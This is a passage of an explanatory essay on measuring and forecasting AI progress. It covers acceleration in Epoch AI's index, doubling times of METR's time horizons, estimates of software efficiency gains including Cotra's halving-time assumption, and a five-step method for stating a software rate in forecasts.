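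Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fitted them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

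All three measures that show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks. Computers can check answers to these tasks automatically, so developers can train models on them by trial and error. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

The test is good evidence of a break, but it can't identify the right curve for a long forecast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost equally well over six months. Unlike a straight line, a hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date, so curves that are hard to tell apart in the data can give completely different forecasts for the next decade. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that curves that level off pose a similar difficulty, because tiny differences can move the predicted ceiling enormously when the data cover only the early, exponential part.

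### Time horizons that double every 3.6 months

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that METR's time horizons were still growing fast in November, doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold a year. In METR's original data, from 2019 to early 2025, they had doubled about every seven months.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the doubling time, but it would change if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks,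 which ErnestScribbler could not test.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used this trend to forecast the best measured horizon at the end of the year. The horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by year-end. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative". However, the 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. By November, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Her median now looks quite good, though the change of tasks makes it hard to score.

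Success on these tasks may not carry over to less tidy work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability with data from inside AI companies. Horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had seen in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps show how risky it is to extend a trend from one kind of task to another, although the extrapolated horizons are not METR's measurements.

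### Why neither trend isolates software

Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons measure what finished models can do, so they combine the effects of better software, more compute and more spending. Epoch points out that reasoning models arrived as developers increased both trial-and-error training and the compute used for each answer. The break it found therefore partly reflects a change in how developers used their compute.

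The rate of software progress depends on how much the horizon grows with effective compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. Suppose horizons grow tenfold a year and training compute grows fivefold. This fits a twofold yearly gain from software if the horizon is proportional to effective compute. It also fits a 20-fold gain if the horizon grows with the square root of effective compute, because effective compute must then grow 100-fold.

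Research effort may also have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR thought AI doing research probably explained most of the acceleration. If that is right, humans did most of the research behind the older trend, and a forecaster who extends it is wrongly assuming that they still do.

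### Cotra's halving time

In her long-range "biological anchors" forecast of 2020, Cotra assumed that better software would halve the compute needed for a given ability every two to three years, an efficiency gain of 26 to 41% a year. This was slower than the 16-month doubling of efficiency that Hernandez and Brown had published the same year. According to Epoch AI, she chose a lower rate partly because developers tune models to benchmarks, so measured progress overstates progress on other tasks.

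Later estimates for language models were much faster. They ranged from a halving every 8.4 months, estimated by Ho and colleagues, to tenfold a year, which was Ho's own guess. But the question isn't fully settled, because Cotra's assumption would have been too fast under the most severe version of Whitfill's correction.

A simplified example shows how strongly the rate affects the date. Suppose that in 2020 some ability needed a trillion times more compute than anyone had, and that available compute doubled every year. If software efficiency grows by a factor of s each year, the wait in years is

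12 / (log₁₀ 2 + log₁₀ s)

| Software progress | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 2.5 years | 28 years | 2048 |
| Threefold a year | 15 years | 2035 |
| Tenfold a year | 9 years | 2029 |

Cotra's actual forecast was far more elaborate, but its median moved in the same direction. It was originally around 2050, and Ho puts her most recent estimate somewhere in the 2030s. Other things besides software also changed in those years, so we can't attribute the whole shift to software.

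### Ten years at three rates

Ho's 80% range of 2- to 50-fold a year looks manageable for a forecast one year ahead. Over ten years it doesn't.

| Yearly gain | Gain after ten years | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law (doubling every two years) | 32-fold | 1.5 |
| 2-fold | 1,024-fold | 3 |
| 10-fold | 10 billion-fold | 10 |
| 50-fold | about 10^17-fold | 17 |

The low and high software rates end up 14 orders of magnitude apart, compared with two orders of magnitude for the ten-year transistor range in the earlier table.

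The higher rates can't plausibly last that long for a fixed level of ability. The largest training runs use about 10^26 FLOP. After ten years of tenfold annual gains, a developer could match today's largest models with 10^16 FLOP, about as much as Gundlach and colleagues used for toy models with a few million parameters. With 50-fold annual gains, it would take about a billion FLOP, roughly what AlexNet needed to process a single photograph. Only the lowest of the three rates gives a believable result, a training run of about 10^23 FLOP.

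Even if forecasters knew the past rate exactly, their forecasts could be far off. If language-model efficiency had grown threefold a year for ten years and behaved like the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, a ten-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of 16 to 76. This estimate applies their relation between rate of improvement and volatility slightly beyond the technologies they studied. It also leaves out runs of good and bad years, which would make the errors larger.

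### Using a software rate in a forecast

A forecaster who needs a software rate can avoid the worst of these errors by working through five steps.

1. Name the baseline, since the same models can show fast progress against an LSTM and almost none against a dense Transformer.

2. State the amount of compute at the start and end of the period. A rate measured while training runs were growing may not apply if they stop growing.

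3. Give the dates, and check whether a trend fitted to the first part of the record predicts the rest. A projection that reaches further ahead than the record reaches back depends mostly on the estimated slope.

4. Say how fast research staff and computing grew during the record, and what the forecast assumes about them. Moore's Law kept its pace only because research effort kept growing.

5. Give a range, and carry it through to the final answer instead of projecting only the middle value.

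With Ho's figures, a two-year forecast might read: "In two years, developers will need 1/100 of the training compute they need now to match today's best models, with an 80% range from 1/4 to 1/2,500. This assumes that training runs and research effort keep growing as they have since 2020."
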